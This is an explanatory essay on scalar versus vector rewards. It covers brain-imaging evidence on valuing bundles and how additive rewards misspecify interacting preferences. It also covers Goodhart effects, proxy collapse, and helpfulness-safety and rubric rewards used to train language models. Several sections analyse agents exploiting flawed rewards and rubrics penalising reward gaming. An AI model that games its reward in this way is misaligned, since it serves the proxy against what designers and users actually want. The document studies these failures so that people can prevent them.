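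Another defense of scalar reward is that an agent could develop separate internal rewards by itself. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet it produced animals with hunger, thirst and taste. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this could happen in a machine, but they say the agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and that building in several rewards from the start is more practical. Their objection is about engineering, so one external reward might still be enough.

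Their argument about safety has a similar gap. They compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paperclips as possible, enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. The danger is real, but it arises because the reward counts only pebbles and has no upper limit. A designer who thinks to include harm to people as a second component could instead subtract that harm from a single reward. Limiting the goal doesn't require a vector either, since a single reward can increase with each of the first hundred pebbles and then stop increasing.

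Evidence that designers make fewer mistakes with vector rewards would support using them. Vamplew and colleagues report some from their own research on avoiding side effects. In some problems, they found that tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely was much harder and slower than tuning one with several objectives.

### Brain signals for bundles

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that one signal could not combine pain and hunger, because pain requires an immediate response while the response to hunger can wait for hours or days. They add that the value of food, as measured in part of the prefrontal cortex, rises when an animal is hungry, so there is no fixed exchange rate between food and water. But a scalar reward doesn't need a fixed exchange rate, because if hunger is part of the state, the same meal can earn more reward when the agent is hungry.

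Other experiments have looked for single brain signals that combine two goods. In *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021) gave 24 people choices between bundles of two milkshakes, one fatty with no added sugar and the other sugary with little fat. They used each person's 504 choices to estimate three indifference curves and picked five bundles on each curve. They showed each person the 15 bundles 24 times while measuring brain activity with fMRI. If a region combines the two amounts into one value, its activity should differ between curves but not between bundles on the same curve.

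The striatum, midbrain and orbitofrontal cortex, which are brain regions involved in reward, showed this pattern. The striatum and orbitofrontal cortex also responded more to a bundle on the highest curve than to one on the lowest, even when the better bundle contained less of one milkshake. As a check, participants bid up to 20 pence for the bundle in half of the trials. They bid more for bundles on higher curves, but their bids showed no trend along a curve.

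The result is weaker than it sounds because the analysis searched for regions with this pattern and excluded those whose activity varied along the curves. Activity in several other regions, mostly in the cortex, did vary along the curves, but Seak and colleagues did not investigate these regions further. The scans also can't separate a bundle's value from the surprise of seeing a better or worse bundle than usual, since the two were correlated at about 0.93. The distinction matters because Vamplew and colleagues argue that dopamine, a chemical messenger released by neurons in the midbrain, signals how far a reward differs from what the animal expected rather than the reward itself.

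Recordings from single neurons support both sides, because the orbitofrontal cortex contains both combined and separate signals for two rewards. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, offered two monkeys bundles of blackcurrant juice and a second drink. When the alternative was an empty bundle, 139 of the 325 neurons that responded to the task followed the monkeys' indifference curves, whether these were convex, straight or concave. A separate set of 144 neurons tracked the amount of only one drink.

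Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, measured interactions more directly. They asked 14 people how much they would pay for foods, household goods and pairs of these. On average, a pair was worth $0.83 plus 73 per cent of each item's separate value. Two items worth $5 each would be worth $8.13 together, giving an interaction term of −$1.87. For two copies of the same item, the estimate is $7.08. In brain scans of the same people, a program trained to predict the value of single items from activity in several prefrontal regions could also predict the value of pairs, so these regions seem to use a similar code for both. However, activity in some prefrontal regions rose less per dollar for pairs than for single items, so a given level of activity didn't correspond to a fixed amount of value.

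Cross and colleagues mention left and right shoes as a case where the pair should be worth more than the sum of its parts, but they paired items without regard to whether they went together. The milkshake experiment doesn't show complementarity either, because although most participants' indifference curves were convex, a simple sum such as log x + log y also has convex indifference curves.

In all of these experiments, the brain values a bundle that it considers as a whole. The results suggest that it can produce one number for a combination, as an agent with a vector reward does when it applies its rule and picks an action. None of the experiments tests whether a brain adds up separate rewards for things obtained at different times. In the milkshake study, for instance, participants saw both amounts in advance and drank the two milkshakes half a second apart. The experiments therefore provide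 little evidence about whether an artificial agent can learn to value a pair of shoes from step-by-step rewards.

### Separate needs

Hamidi and Deacon cite newer findings against a single reward signal in the brain. Lee and colleagues reported in 2024 that different dopamine neurons respond to errors in predicting different features, whereas in the standard account they all send the same signal. In 2025 Weber and colleagues described several independent pathways that carry rewards from inside the body before dopamine becomes involved. These pathways are better evidence for separate rewards than the varied dopamine signals, because a learner with one reward could also divide its prediction error among the features it uses to make predictions.

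Simulations can test whether separate rewards help an artificial agent. The usual scalar approach to bodily needs is homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a reward for bringing its internal levels closer to their targets. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes this approach as a way to explain adaptive behaviour. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared such an agent with one made of four modules. Both had to keep four slowly falling levels near a target of 5 by visiting resources in different corners of a grid. Each module learned from a reward for only one need, and the modular agent chose its moves by adding up the modules' estimates of each move's value. The two agents had about the same number of adjustable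 parameters.

The single-reward agent needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The modular agent did as well or better with almost none, perhaps because each module was regularly taken to places that suited the others. The modular agent also stabilised its levels sooner. Halfway through the run, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one level at 20. The single-reward agent then lost control of its other levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept its other levels steady.

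Some of this difference may come from the reward formulas, because the two agents did not have the same objective. The single reward was based on the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations from the targets. Each module's reward was based on the square of one deviation. The table shows what these formulas pay for reducing one shortage from 3 to 2:

| Other needs | Single reward | Modules' rewards added up |
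|---|---|---|
| All at their targets | 5 | 5 |
| One other also short by 3 | 2.9 | 5 |
| One other fixed at 20, which is 15 too high | 0.14 | 5 |

If the single reward still included the fixed level, as the formula implies, the agent lost most of its incentive to regulate the other three. A fairer test would give the single-reward agent the sum of the squared deviations.

The experiment also doesn't test whether modules can handle interacting goals, because Dulberg and colleagues scored both agents by adding up the four deviations. The modular agent likewise adds up its modules' estimates. If one module were rewarded for left shoes and another for right shoes, neither module's estimate would include the extra value of a pair. The simulation does suggest that separate rewards can make learning faster and more robust, even for a goal that a single reward can express. A follow-up, *Having multiple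 selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that this may be why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves".

### Many drives and survival limits

Hamidi and Deacon reject the idea that evolved creatures simply maximise a reward, but they concede that "multiplicity alone does not defeat the reward hypothesis". A fixed formula can combine any number of drives into a single scalar, and if their importance depends on the situation, the situation can be part of the state. This weakens much of the biological case for vector rewards, including the argument from the changing value of food.

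Hamidi and Deacon's own objection is that a drive is a minimum standard to meet, not a quantity to maximise, because body temperature and blood chemistry have lethal limits. They compare an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk below a limit to an agent with a constraint on its average results. As with the taxi firm that must be punctual on average, such a constraint can violate the axiom of independence, and the best policy may be to forage with probability one half. Under an ordinary expected reward, at least one best policy is always deterministic, so such a mixture can't be strictly better than every deterministic policy.

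But a lethal limit applies to an animal's actual condition, not its average. An animal that freezes half the time and overheats the other half will die, even if its average temperature is ideal. The goal of staying alive can be given a utility of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, which satisfies independence. Some needs do average out. Food eaten on Monday can make up for a lean Tuesday because the animal stores the surplus as fat, and a reward that depends on its fat reserves can account for this.

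Hamidi and Deacon's other objection, that evolution does not rank grass against grasshoppers, matters less for artificial agents. They say they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms, and a designer who wants an agent to fetch shoes or dispense medicine can usually say which outcomes are better.

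## What goes wrong when an additive reward stands in for an interacting preference

Designers often use an additive reward even when the parts of a goal interact. This causes *misspecification*, a mismatch between the reward an agent receives and the preference the designer meant it to express. Such a reward can describe typical bundles fairly well and still lead an agent to a terrible one.

### The best additive fit

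Suppose a designer sees each of the four bundles equally often, knows their utilities, and looks for the additive formula with the smallest average squared error. Let x be 1 if the bundle contains the first object and 0 if it doesn't, and define y the same way for the second. The best weight for an object is the average utility of the bundles that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't. Bundles with a left shoe average 1/2 and bundles without one average 0, so the left shoe gets a weight of 1/2, and so does the right. A constant of −1/4 makes the average prediction equal the average utility, so the formula is x/2 + y/2 − 1/4.

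| Example | Best additive formula | Neither | One | Both | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | −1/4 + x/2 + y/2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Two thirds |
| Books | 1/4 + x/2 + y/2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | Two thirds |
| Medicines | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

For the shoes, the squared distances of the four utilities from their average add up to 3/4 and the formula's squared errors add up to 1/4, so the formula explains two thirds of the variance.

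The medicines are the worst case. Each adds 1 for a patient who isn't taking the other and subtracts 1 for a patient who is. These effects cancel, so both weights are zero, and a designer who looked only at the weights would conclude that neither medicine does anything. An agent with this reward has no reason to avoid giving both.

In all three examples, the formula is wrong on every bundle by a quarter of the size of the interaction term. No additive formula can make all four errors smaller than that. An additive formula has an interaction term of zero, so the sizes of its four errors must add up to at least the size of the true interaction term.

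Less balanced data can make the fit look better and the result worse. If nobody in the data took both medicines, the formula x + y matches the other three bundles perfectly, but an agent that maximises it gives every patient both.

### Ten coins to spend on shoes

Suppose the agent can now buy any number of shoes with 10 coins, where a left shoe costs 1 coin and a right shoe costs 1.1. If utility is the number of pairs, the agent should buy four pairs for 8.4 coins, since a fifth would bring the total to 10.5. But the fitted reward adds 1/2 for each shoe, left or right, so the agent buys ten left shoes. Swapping even one for a right shoe would bring the total to 10.1. The ten left shoes get a fitted reward of 4.75 but make no pairs.

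The data contained at most one shoe of each kind, but fuller data would not prevent the mistake. If the designer fits a linear formula to all 121 combinations of 0 to 10 left shoes and 0 to 10 right shoes, the agent still buys ten left shoes. The best linear formula is about −1.8 + x/2 + y/2, which explains 75 per cent of the variance. It undervalues balanced bundles by 1.8 and overvalues very lopsided ones, by as much as 3.2 when one kind outnumbers the other by ten. Only two of the 121 combinations are that lopsided, so they have little effect on the fit, but the agent picks one of them.

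A curved additive formula, in which each further shoe of a kind can count for less, does much better here. The best such formula gives a reward of 10/11 for the first shoe of each kind, 9/11 for the second, and so on down to 1/11 for the tenth. It explains 80 per cent of the variance, only slightly more than before, yet the agent now buys five left shoes and four right ones, which make four pairs. But the improvement depends on the prices. If right shoes cost 3 coins, the agent could afford two pairs, but it buys seven left shoes and one right one.

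Employers face a similar problem when a job's tasks are complements for the employer but substitutes for the worker. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, find that the best pay scheme has to make the worker treat the tasks as complements too, by reserving large rewards for success at more than one task. A designer could similarly reward the shoe buyer only for pairs.

### Searching harder for the highest reward

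With 10 coins, the agent can afford 56 different bundles, including the empty one. Among these, bundles with more shoes tend to contain more pairs, until the very last step:

| Shoes in the bundle | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| Average number of pairs | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 0 |

So a weak search can do better than a thorough one. An agent that buys an affordable bundle at random gets 1.25 pairs on average. If it draws five bundles at random and buys the one with the highest fitted reward, it averages 1.7 pairs. If it draws a hundred, it finds the bundle of ten left shoes about five times in six, and its average falls to 0.33.

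This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested many environments and rewards and found that optimising an imperfect reward past some critical point often lowers performance on the true one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the law "strong" when the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises to its maximum, as happens with the shoe buyer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) generalises the point about weak search, proving that for any amount of information about the true goal, however small, some reward carrying that much improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

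Another way to restrain the search is to keep the agent close to familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a *reference policy*, under which the stand-in reward and the true reward are correlated, and penalises the agent for visiting situations much more often than the reference policy does. The penalty guarantees an improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the penalty has to be stronger when the correlation is weaker.

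For the shoe buyer, suppose the reference policy picks one of the 56 bundles at random. The fitted reward then has a correlation of 0.44 with the number of pairs. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance from the reference policy. This is 55 for always buying ten left shoes but only 4.6 for choosing at random among the ten bundles with nine shoes. An agent subject to this penalty would strongly favor the second policy, which yields 2 pairs on average. That is more than the reference policy's 1.25 but only half the number the agent could have bought.

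### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a different fault, a reward that omits some of what a person values. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together forever. The person gives a robot a *proxy*, a stand-in utility function that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to push the proxy as high as it can.

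Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the plain sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and each pair moves together:

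| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot does good at first, then undoes it, and finally leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with *sensitivity*, the utility gained from a little more of an attribute divided by the resources it uses. Sensitivity falls as an attribute grows if extra units are worth less (diminishing marginal utility) or use more resources (rising opportunity cost). In the example, every unit adds 1 to utility, but a small increase in an attribute at level s uses 2s times that amount of the resource, so sensitivity is 1/(2s). Revenue's sensitivity starts at 1/2 and well-being's at 1/14. These values have swapped by the time revenue reaches 7 and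 well-being falls to 1, but the robot keeps increasing revenue because the proxy doesn't include well-being.

If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, since otherwise the robot could still sacrifice some of it to raise the proxy. The main theorem is stronger. Under two conditions, true utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the person leaves out. The first condition is, roughly, that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or brings true utility below that level. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The table doesn't meet the second condition, because its attributes stop at zero.

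The proof starts with any level of utility. The first condition ensures that, among the possible states that reach this level, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state that reaches the chosen level, so its utility must be below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the first condition is necessary. Without it, some incomplete proxy would let the robot keep returning to an acceptable level of utility.

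They analyse three remedies:

- The robot keeps the omitted attributes fixed. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility. But in the example, fixing diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for improving anything else. It is also hard to build a robot that leaves alone attributes nobody has listed.
- The person changes the proxy at regular intervals or switches the robot off. If the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it never wastes resources, the person can keep choosing the most sensitive attributes as the proxy, and small enough steps will then raise utility. In the example, this means using revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then stopping.
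- The two methods together can reach the best possible state. In each round, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot keeps the rest fixed. The recommender could first trade well-being for revenue until both are at 5, then diversity for engagement in the same way. The proof assumes a concave utility function and a convex resource limit.

### Omission and wrong interaction

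The true utility and the proxy in the recommender example are both sums, so their parts don't interact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a set of sufficient conditions for utility to collapse, one of which is that utility is additively separable. So an incomplete reward can do unlimited harm even when the parts of the goal are neither complements nor substitutes.

The shoe buyer's reward has the opposite problem. It includes both kinds of shoe and weights them equally, as it should, but leaves out the interaction between them. The agent buys no right shoes, just as it would if the reward ignored them, but the two faults need different corrections. Adding diversity and well-being to the recommender's proxy solves its problem completely, because a robot that maximises the sum of all four attributes brings each to 5. The shoe reward has no missing object to add, and changing its weights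 doesn't help. The agent buys ten left shoes if right shoes earn up to 11 per cent more than left ones, and nine right shoes if they earn any more than that.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty rewards into three kinds: those that give the right considerations the wrong relative importance, those that measure a consideration by the wrong quantity, and those that measure it over too narrow a domain. The shoe buyer's reward doesn't fit any of these well, which suggests that a designer could check for all three and still miss the fault.

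Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't represent the medicines at all, because it assumes that more of any attribute is always better.

### Learning a reward of the wrong form

Designers often estimate a reward from people's judgements or behaviour instead of writing it themselves. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study cases where people score something both on several criteria and overall, as in reviews of hotels or scientific papers. They assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. This assumption allows for complements and redundancy but not for exclusion.

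In one simulation, the true overall score was a Leontief utility of two criteria, each rated from 1 to 5. Kitch and Shah compared linear regression with their own method, which can fit any non-decreasing function but stays close to a linear one when a linear one fits the data well. With 50 ratings, linear regression's error was about 1.2 times that of their method. With 1,000 ratings it was over 13 times as large, because linear regression had stopped improving at around 400. The additive form therefore adds little error when data are scarce, but a designer who keeps it gains almost nothing from collecting more ratings after that point.

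Kitch and Shah also prove that for some preferences, every additive formula misranks at least a fixed share of all pairs of items, however many criteria and levels there are. This holds even if the formula can rescale each criterion and the total. The proof builds on a ranking with two criteria and three levels each, the same size as Fishburn's table of tea and biscuits. It doesn't establish how large the share is, so an additive formula may still be accurate enough to use, even though it can't come arbitrarily close to a perfect fit.

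Kitch and Shah also show that an additive formula can give unequal weights to parts that matter equally. Suppose a designer fits ax + by, where x and y count left and right shoes, to data on 100 pairs plus 90 single left shoes and 10 single right ones. The true utility treats left and right alike, but the best-fitting weights are 0.09 for a left shoe and 0.83 for a right one. A single shoe is worth nothing, so each one in the data lowers the weight for its side, and there are nine times as many left ones. Kitch and Shah warn that this effect could have reversed the conclusions of a 2023 study of how experts weigh novelty against feasibility.

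On real hotel ratings, their method removed up to 69 per cent of the error that a better formula could remove, but this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. Travellers' preferences are evidently not quite linear, but for someone who only wants to predict the next rating, assuming that they are adds little error.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption that rewards simply add up over time. In one task, an agent had to collect a key before a treasure was worth anything. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the total value of a run, and a program supplied the training totals in place of human judges.

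| Model | Error in total value | Error in reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up independent rewards | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Three models with memory | 0.36 to 0.49 | 0.001 to 0.010 |

The additive model's error per step looks tiny, and a designer who checked only that number might accept the model, but such errors can add up over runs of up to 100 steps. Early and colleagues trained agents only on the models with memory, so the experiment doesn't measure how badly an agent trained on the additive model would behave. They found that agents given the true rewards performed poorly when they couldn't observe whether they had the key.

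*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from how someone behaves, and assuming that the reward is additive can mislead it. Suppose patients visit two rooms, each with a different medicine. Each patient tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first medicine, and those who skip it take the second, so every patient takes exactly one. Half the patients take the medicine in each room. If a learner records only the room number and assumes that people choose better options more often, it infers that taking and leaving the medicine are equally good. An agent that copies these frequencies separately in each room gives a quarter of patients both medicines and another quarter neither.

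Most theory on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning concerns a different assumption, the *behavioural model* that links a person's reward to their actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the reward ranks all policies correctly. They prove that the error can reach about 0.5, which they consider very large, if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount or about how actions change the state. But the learner can be wrong by any amount about how consistently people pick the better option and still rank all policies correctly.

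The result about discounts follows from the shaping terms described earlier, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), which don't affect behaviour. Suppose the true discount is 0.90 but the learner assumes 0.91. It can't rule out a reward that includes 10,000 times a shaping term with γ = 0.91, because that term wouldn't affect behaviour if the discount were 0.91. Under the true discount, the term leaves a remainder of 0.01 × 10,000 × Φ(next state), or 100Φ(next state), which can outweigh the rest of the reward.

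In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) agree that small, carefully chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but prove that under certain assumptions the error grows only in proportion to the error in the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate reply that one of these assumptions is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between rewards. Two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders, as when one gives +0.001 for each can and the other gives −0.001.

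These results don't bound the harm from assuming an additive preference, because Skalse and Abate assume that both the true and the inferred reward are Markov. Their longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), makes the same assumption. They do suggest restricting the set of possible rewards to avoid the worst errors, but warn that the set must still contain the true reward. Allowing only additive rewards is an obvious restriction, but it excludes the true reward if the person's preferences interact.

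### When an additive reward is harmless

When interactions are weak, an additive reward can stay close to the true utility. In *Approximate Modularity Revisited*, Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2016) compare the sum of the utilities of any two groups of objects with the utility of the combined group plus that of the overlap. For two single objects, the difference between these sums is the size of the interaction term. If the difference is at most ε for every two groups, some additive formula is within 12.65ε of the true utility on every bundle, however many objects there are. In *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant*, Ho and Kania (2026) study a version that checks only groups without overlap and requires the formula to give the empty bundle 0. They lower the constant for this version from 38.8 to 18.71, and it can't be less than 3.

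Such a bound also limits how much an agent can lose by maximizing the formula. If the formula is within Δ of the true value for every bundle, it overestimates the chosen bundle by at most Δ and underestimates the best bundle by at most Δ, so the agent loses at most 2Δ. With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.25.

But the condition covers groups, and tiny interactions between single objects can accumulate. If each pair among 100 objects has an interaction term of 0.01, two groups of 50 have 2,500 pairs between them, and those terms add up to a gap of 25. Finding the right formula is also harder than knowing that it exists. Feige and colleagues give a method that needs the values of only about as many bundles as there are objects, but its error can grow with the square root of the bundle's size.

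When utility changes smoothly, an additive formula is more accurate over a narrow range. Suppose utility is xy and the agent has 10 of each good. An additive formula that values each further unit at 10 predicts a utility of 120 for 11 of each, close to the true 121. For 20 of each, it predicts 300, but the true utility is 400. The designer can keep the formula accurate by updating it as the agent's holdings change, much as the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper updates the proxy. With shoes, an additive formula can be exactly correct over a limited range. Someone with 20 spare left shoes can value each right shoe at 1 and each further left shoe at 0 until the spare left shoes run out.

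Some constraints keep the agent away from the bundles that an additive reward ranks wrongly. If the recommender's true utility were the smallest of its four attributes, or their product, an additive reward would still lead it to set each attribute to 5, which maximizes the sum, the minimum and the product. This happens because the resource limit uses squares, so an uneven state uses more of the resource than an even one with the same total. If a pharmacy dispenses only one medicine to each patient, x + y ranks every possible outcome correctly. And if the shop sells each customer at most five shoes of each kind, the buyer with 10 coins takes five of one kind and four of the other, making four pairs. If the shop later drops the limit, the same agent goes back to buying ten left shoes.

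## How language models are rewarded for several things at once

The shoe buyer bought ten left shoes because its reward assigned a separate value to each shoe. The usual way of training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoids this problem. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that score well.

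The reward model scores the whole response at once, so it can in principle represent any interaction between the parts. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) describes the standard method, which treats the difference between two scores as a measure of how reliably people prefer one response to the other. A difference of 0 means they choose each half the time, and a difference of 1 means they choose the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time. Suppose people find a recipe with only the ingredients, or only the cooking steps, no better than no recipe, but choose a complete recipe over any of these 73 per cent of the time. Then the complete recipe scores 1 and the other three score 0, as with the shoes. There is also no need to add an inventory to the state, because a language model chooses each word based on all the earlier text.

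Designers often add the scores from separate reward models, such as one for helpfulness and another for safety. *One Model for All* (2026) describes earlier methods that use weighted sums to train language models on several objectives. Each reward model can still represent interactions within a response, but the sum can't make the value of helpfulness depend on safety.

### Helpfulness and safety

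*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a user who asks for the exact battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. The user might be planning a display or an attack. The table gives four possible responses made-up scores from 0 to 1 and combines those scores in four ways. One of these, the veto, counts helpfulness only if the response is perfectly safe.

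| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Minimum | Product | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General advice with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0 |
| General advice | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum scores full instructions and a bare refusal equally. If helpfulness counts for more than safety, the instructions score higher than the refusal, and if it counts for over 3.5 times as much, they score highest of the four responses. Giving helpfulness slightly less weight than safety puts all four in a sensible order. But no choice of weights makes the sum depend on whether the helpful responses are also the safe ones. Suppose one model gives half its users full instructions and the other half bare refusals. Another gives half its users ideal answers and the other half answers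 that are neither helpful nor safe. As with the lotteries over shoes, any weighted sum scores the two models equally, although the second is clearly better.

The minimum, the product and the veto all give 1 to a response that is fully helpful and safe and 0 to one that lacks either quality. Their interaction term is therefore +1, the same as for the shoes. The three rules differ on partial scores. The added help outweighs the risky detail under the minimum and the product, but not under the veto. Making that response even more helpful would not raise its reward under the minimum, because safety is its lower score. Under the product, an extra 0.1 of helpfulness would add 0.07.

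To train GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score. In the method Yuan and colleagues describe, a severe violation of the safety policy gets a safety score of 0, which makes the whole reward 0, and a minor one gets an intermediate score. The helpfulness score is high if the response either does what the user asked or helps in another way, such as by suggesting safe alternatives. So the two kinds of help are roughly redundant, while helpfulness and safety are complements.

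Yuan and colleagues compared this training with training a similar model to refuse unsafe requests, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and four responses to each. The model trained with the new method was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It was also more helpful. The comparison doesn't show how much the product contributed, because the new method also changed the example responses the model learned from before reinforcement learning, and neither model was trained with a weighted sum.

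### Checklists for medical advice

For tasks without a single correct answer, designers often use a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. Another language model, the judge, applies it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to get a reward from a rubric. The judge can check each criterion separately, and a program then adds up the weights of the criteria the response meets. Or the judge can use the whole list to give one overall score, which can reflect any interactions it detects between criteria.

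*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares these and other rules on medical questions, using the small open model Qwen3-4B. It reports two scores, both assigned by an AI judge. *Coverage* is the score on a detailed checklist for each question, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Results for trained models are averages over three training runs.

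| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

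The paper's own method, ProRubric, rewrites the checklist as two to five groups of criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. The model trained with ProRubric wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

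Rewarding a group of criteria only when all of them are met changes how much each improvement adds to the expected reward. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model meets two easy ones 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 20 per cent of the time, independently. If each criterion is worth a third of a point, raising any of these chances by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the expected reward. If the model instead earns 1 point only for meeting all three, the same improvement adds 0.081 for the hard criterion and 0.018 for an easy one.

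The researchers also measured these incentives directly by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the rewards changed. Merely rewording an answer changed each reward by about 1 point.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
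| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping removed the reward for name-dropping, but leaving out the most important advice still barely lowered the reward. This may be because the original model's answers already failed most groups, and an omission can't reduce the credit for a group that has already failed.

The paper's own results suggest that the weighted sum accounts for less than half of the fall in appropriateness, although the paper presents it as the cause. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and an overall score recovered 38 per cent. The paper attributes the remaining loss to ProRubric still adding up its groups, but a version with just one group, and so nothing to add up, reached only 36.9. Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier attributed a similar decline to rubrics that leave out important failures. That explanation fits the remaining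 loss better, since the checklists reward extra material and rarely penalise burying the main point. If so, the reward omits important criteria as well as the interaction between criteria.

With the summed reward, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing.

### Vetoes and prerequisites

Other designers keep the weighted sum and add a veto. *CARE* (2026) sets the sum to zero if a response breaks any of its rules against gaming the reward. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, a confirmed error of a kind listed in the rubric cancels the credit for the final answer and all other criteria. *RUBAS* (2026) has a milder rule for AI agents that use software tools. Breaking a strict safety rule lowers the score on one dimension of the agent's behaviour, but the scores are still added together, so good scores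 elsewhere can offset some of the penalty.

A veto can create an interaction that its designers may not have intended. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. A response that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 1 on three equally weighted essential criteria therefore gets a reward of 0. Raising either of the lower scores to 1 increases the reward to 0.93, and raising the other as well adds only 0.07. The interaction term is 1 − 0.93 − 0.93 + 0 = −0.87, so the two improvements are nearly redundant, and the model has a strong incentive to make one of them but little incentive to make both.

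Strict rules can also leave a model with little to learn from. The training method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* samples eight responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the average. With all the criteria in one group, all eight responses got the same reward about two thirds of the time, and in those cases the model learned nothing. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, with an appropriateness of 36.3.

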